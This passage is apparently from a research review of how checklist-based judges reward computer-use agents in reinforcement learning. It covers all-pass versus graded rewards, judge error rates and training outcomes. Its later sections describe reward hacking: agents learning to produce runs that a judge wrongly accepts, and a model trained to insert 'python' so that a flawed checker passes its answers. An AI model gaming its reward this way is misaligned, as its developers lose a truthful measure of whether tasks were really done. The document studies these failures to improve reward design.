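The all-pass rule avoids rewarding near misses, but it makes rewards rare on demanding tasks. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, who design tasks for agents, describe the product as "exponentially sparse". If an agent meets each requirement 70% of the time, and independently, it will often fail every attempt in a group of eight:

| Requirements | Runs that meet all of them | Groups of eight without a success |
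|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 3% |
| 6 | 12% | 37% |
| 9 | 4% | 72% |

When all eight runs in a group fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. Averaging the item verdicts would still distinguish a run that met eight requirements from one that met two.

WebGym keeps the all-pass rule but derives easier tasks from some of the harder ones. An agent that can't complete a task with nine facts may complete a smaller version and earn the full reward for it. This gives some of the benefit of partial credit without rewarding an incomplete answer to the harder task. It doesn't help with tasks that have only one or two facts, because they have no easier versions.

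One experiment compares graded and yes-or-no rewards from the same judge. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, built a judge that scores seven general qualities of a run, such as how much of the task it completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. It doesn't list the requirements of the particular task. They trained the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on presentation tasks in LibreOffice Impress with different versions of the reward, and measured its success on test tasks with the official rules:

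| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Official rules, yes or no | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded, plus scores for each step | 38.8% |

The graded reward did slightly worse than the yes-or-no reward from the same judge, and did better only after the researchers added scores for individual steps. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so the differences between the SeekJudge versions are uncertain. SeekJudge grades general qualities, so partial credit for individual requirements might work differently.

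A final overall verdict is another way to avoid the strictness of the all-pass rule. *OS-Themis* has a final judge read the verdicts on all milestones. Removing that judge and requiring every milestone to pass cut recall from 82.3% to 5.0% and precision from 92.8% to 89.7%.

A milestone is an intermediate step, so an agent can fail one, recover and still complete the task. It can't make up for exceeding a user's price limit, which is a requirement. The result therefore doesn't imply that an all-pass rule over requirements would reject 95% of successful runs. It is a reason to keep the agent's method off an all-pass list, where WebJudge's sorting rule would put it.

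### Which misses should count?

To count a task as successful, WebJudge requires exact filter ranges, while the Universal Verifier requires that a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose a user wants a desk lamp for under $50, and the agent filters for lamps under $25 and picks one. WebJudge would fail the run because the filter is too narrow, although the lamp meets the user's condition. The Universal Verifier would probably accept it. But if the user had asked for the highest-rated lamp under $50, the best one might cost $40, and the filter would have hidden it, so a reasonable user could object too. WebJudge's exact rule is most useful when the task asks for the best or cheapest item, because a wrong filter can change the answer.

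An exact rule is useful in training because the judge can apply it the same way each time. The agent learns to set filters carefully, even where a different range would do no harm. A reasonable-user test is closer to what the user wants, but its boundary is vague. A judge that accepts a price rounded by a few cents might also accept somewhat larger differences, and training would then give the agent no reason to avoid them.

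The rule for combining verdicts determines when someone has to settle such questions. Under the all-pass rule, whoever writes the list has to leave out any item a user wouldn't mind the agent missing. With mandatory items, the writer has to mark which misses are serious. A final verdict leaves the decision until the judge model has seen the run. The model can then account for unexpected circumstances, but it can also be swayed by a plausible explanation from the agent. None of the training studies below compares the strict and lenient standards.

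### False successes and false failures in training

*OS-Themis* uses a simple model to explain how the two kinds of error affect training. The agent produces a good run with probability p and a bad one otherwise. The judge accepts good runs with probability ρ, its recall, and bad runs with probability α, its false positive rate. The average reward is

pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

Raising p by one percentage point therefore raises the average reward by ρ − α points. If ρ is 0.7 and α is 0.2, the training signal is half as strong as a perfect judge's. If the judge accepts bad runs as often as good ones, there is no training signal.

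In this formula, raising the false positive rate by one point weakens the signal as much as lowering recall by one point. The paper's preference for avoiding false successes is based on precision, which even a small false positive rate can lower when few runs succeed.

The researchers followed this preference when they chose a role for their reviewing model. The judge reached 88.7% precision and 86.4% recall when the reviewer was an adviser that made suggestions, and 92.8% precision and 82.3% recall when it was a critic that looked for flaws. They chose the critic, although the published figures imply that ρ − α is about 0.76 for both. They don't report training an agent with each version, which would show whether the extra precision was worth the lost recall.

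*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic rewards used to train language models. In one coding experiment, researchers added different mixtures of errors while keeping ρ − α at 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without added errors, 16.0 when most of the errors were false failures, and 14.6 when most were false successes. Both mixtures lowered the score by much more than the 1.4 points between them.

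The effect of a judge's errors also depends on how the training method treats failed runs. WebGym's agent learns only from runs that earn a reward, so a false failure removes a good example, while a false success gives the agent a bad one to copy. Bai and colleagues accept their rubrics' lower recall because the agent copies fewer mistakes, even though it needs more runs to learn from. A false failure can do more damage in GRPO. If the judge rejects one of two equally good runs, the rejected run gets a negative advantage and training makes its actions less likely.

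Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to produce whatever reliably triggers a false success. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model trained with it ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't have this effect.

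This suggests that errors in the list could be more dangerous than careless checking. The agent can't count on a judge sometimes misreading a price, but if the list leaves out the price limit, every run that breaks only that limit can pass. Similarly, if the list for the Porsche task requires sorting by price, the agent could learn to press the sort button and open the first car, even on a site that puts sponsored cars at the top.

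An extra requirement would instead make the agent waste some steps. If the checklist required the dealer's telephone number, the agent would learn to look for it every time. Until it learned to, runs that gave the user everything else would earn no reward.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Sumyk and Kosovan's reward correction, (v − f) / (1 − f − m), requires estimates of the judge's two error rates, f and m. They set aside 20 of the 60 tasks they had written for each application and compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, estimating the rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux.

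The correction helped most when Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system. Those agents scored 5.1 points higher on average than agents trained on the raw verdicts. With one agent for all three systems, the correction added only about 1.6 points. They also warn that the error rates may change as the agent improves, because it starts to produce different kinds of runs. An estimate from the start of training could be wrong by the end.

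If the whole group shared the same two error rates, the correction would have no effect in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's formula cancels both. Sumyk and Kosovan used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the size of the rewards can affect training, so the correction may have helped partly by changing the scale of the updates.

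With a list of requirements, researchers could make a finer correction by estimating f and m for each requirement, correcting each verdict and multiplying the results. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 20% of unmet requirements and wrongly rejects 3% of met ones. A requirement contributes (1 − 0.2) / 0.77 = 1.04 if the judge accepts it and (0 − 0.2) / 0.77 = −0.26 if it doesn't. An unmet requirement therefore contributes 0.2 × 1.04 − 0.8 × 0.26 = 0 on average. A near miss would also earn nothing on average, which a correction based on the whole run can't ensure.

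GRPO wouldn't cancel this correction, because the correction changes the rewards of different runs by different amounts. But it would work only if errors on different requirements were independent, and it couldn't correct for a requirement missing from the list. None of these studies tries it.

### What the training runs found

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with WebGym's all-pass reward, and its success rate on 1,167 test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Each test task came from a different website, and none of those sites appeared in training. GPT-4o without this training solved 27.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5 solved 29.8% of a sample of 300.

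The gain can't all come from the reward. The researchers also had the agent keep a written memory of what it had found, and they removed from the training data any steps that left the screen unchanged. The agent learned less when they left out either change. They don't report training it without the rubric. WebGym's evaluator also scores the test runs, so an agent that had learned to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses could appear to improve more than it did.

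Xue, Liao and colleagues measured success more independently. Their training method, ACuRL, uses CUAJudge's yes-or-no verdict as the reward, but they scored the trained agents by the official rules of existing benchmarks. In each round, GPT-5 wrote 256 new tasks for each application, making them harder or easier depending on how the agent had done. Over three rounds, success in the application used for training rose by 3 to 29 points. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved from 31.1% to 40.7% on Impress and from 10.8% to 28.0% on KAlgebra, a mathematics program.

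These gains show that an agent can learn useful skills from a key-point judge, but not that the key points were necessary, because the main experiments vary the tasks and keep the judge the same. Success on Impress reached only 36.4% when the researchers wrote new tasks without considering the agent's earlier results, and ended at 32.6% when they kept using the first round's tasks.

*OS-Themis* comes closer to a comparison with a single-verdict judge. The researchers trained agents on 96 phone tasks with rewards from either OS-Themis or ZeroGUI, which gives one overall verdict. Both judges ran on Qwen3-VL-235B. The official rules of AndroidWorld gave these success rates:

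| Agent | Before training | Trained with ZeroGUI | Trained with OS-Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3% | 46.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6% | 51.7% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis gave better results for both agents, but it can check milestones throughout the run, while ZeroGUI uses only the last two screenshots. The difference could therefore come from ZeroGUI having less evidence rather than from the milestones. It is also small for the larger agent, at 3 points, or three or four of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks.

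Wan and colleagues trained the same two agents with four different rewards. They used tasks from three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, Impress and the operating system itself. Each part had only 12 to 24 training tasks, and each agent trained for 75 steps with groups of eight runs. The official rules measured the average success rate on separate test tasks:

| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
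|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge produced the best agents, although it doesn't list the task's requirements. On average, they scored 3.3 points higher than agents trained on the official rules, with a standard error of about 1.15 points. CUAJudge does list requirements. Of the two agents trained with it, one scored slightly higher than the same agent trained on the official rules, and the other scored about 5 points lower.

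This isn't a fair test of listing requirements either, because SeekJudge gives graded scores and judges each step, while CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave yes-or-no rewards. Wan and colleagues also adjusted SeekJudge's scoring using the official rules' labels for about 1,000 runs from the training environments. Without this adjustment, UI-TARS still did 6.1 points better on Impress when trained with SeekJudge than with the official rules. They don't report such a test for the other settings.

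None of these published runs shows whether the checklist itself caused the agent's improvement. To test that, researchers would have to train the same agent twice with the same judge model and screenshots, once with the checklist and once without it. Judging by the variation in Wan and colleagues' results, an experiment the size of theirs would reliably detect a difference of about 3 points.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

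The strongest evidence of agents exploiting a judge that uses a list comes from the same experiment. During training, Wan and colleagues scored every run by Qwen3-VL-8B with both the reward in use and the official rules. If the agent is really improving, the two pass rates should rise together. The table shows the changes in pass rate in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of task. A positive gap means more runs passed the judge than passed the rules.

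| Reward | Rise by the judge | Rise by the rules | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at the start of training and more lenient by the end, when at least 17.7% of runs passed CUAJudge but failed the rules. Its prompts hadn't changed, so the agent had apparently learned to produce runs that the judge wrongly accepted. Testing the judge on runs from before training would not have revealed this, because it accepted too few runs at that point.

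OS-Themis, by contrast, stayed stricter than the rules throughout, and the agent improved slowly. Measured by the rules, the agent gained about 5 points with either judge, compared with 16 points when trained on the rules themselves. In this experiment, exploiting CUAJudge wasted much of the training but didn't lower the agent's score under the rules.

Xue, Liao and colleagues had people check 96 runs from each of ACuRL's three rounds and found that CUAJudge's precision was 98.0%, 89.1% and 95.8%. They take this as a sign that the agents weren't exploiting the judge. At the end of Wan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, at most 82% of the runs CUAJudge accepted could have passed the official rules.

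Some of the disagreement may exist because one study used people and the other used rules, which can reject valid runs. But these rejections would explain why the gap grew by 25 points only if the agent increasingly found correct solutions that the rules didn't recognize.

The training tasks are another possible explanation. ACuRL gave its agents new tasks in each round, while Wan and colleagues reused a small set for 75 steps. An agent that repeats the same few tasks has more chances to find a mistake in a particular checklist and exploit it. In ACuRL's test with a fixed set of tasks, success on Impress fell from 34.2% to 32.6% as training continued, which fits this explanation. Xue, Liao and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. They don't report whether CUAJudge's pass rate kept rising at the same time. A rising pass rate would suggest that the agent was exploiting the judge.

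Even in Wan and colleagues' experiment, it isn't clear whether the agent learned to satisfy the list or to mislead the model that checks it. Researchers could find out by having people examine runs from late in training that CUAJudge accepted and the rules rejected. If those runs met every key point, a requirement was missing from the list or worded too loosely. If they didn't, the judge misread the evidence, and a better list wouldn't have prevented the reward.
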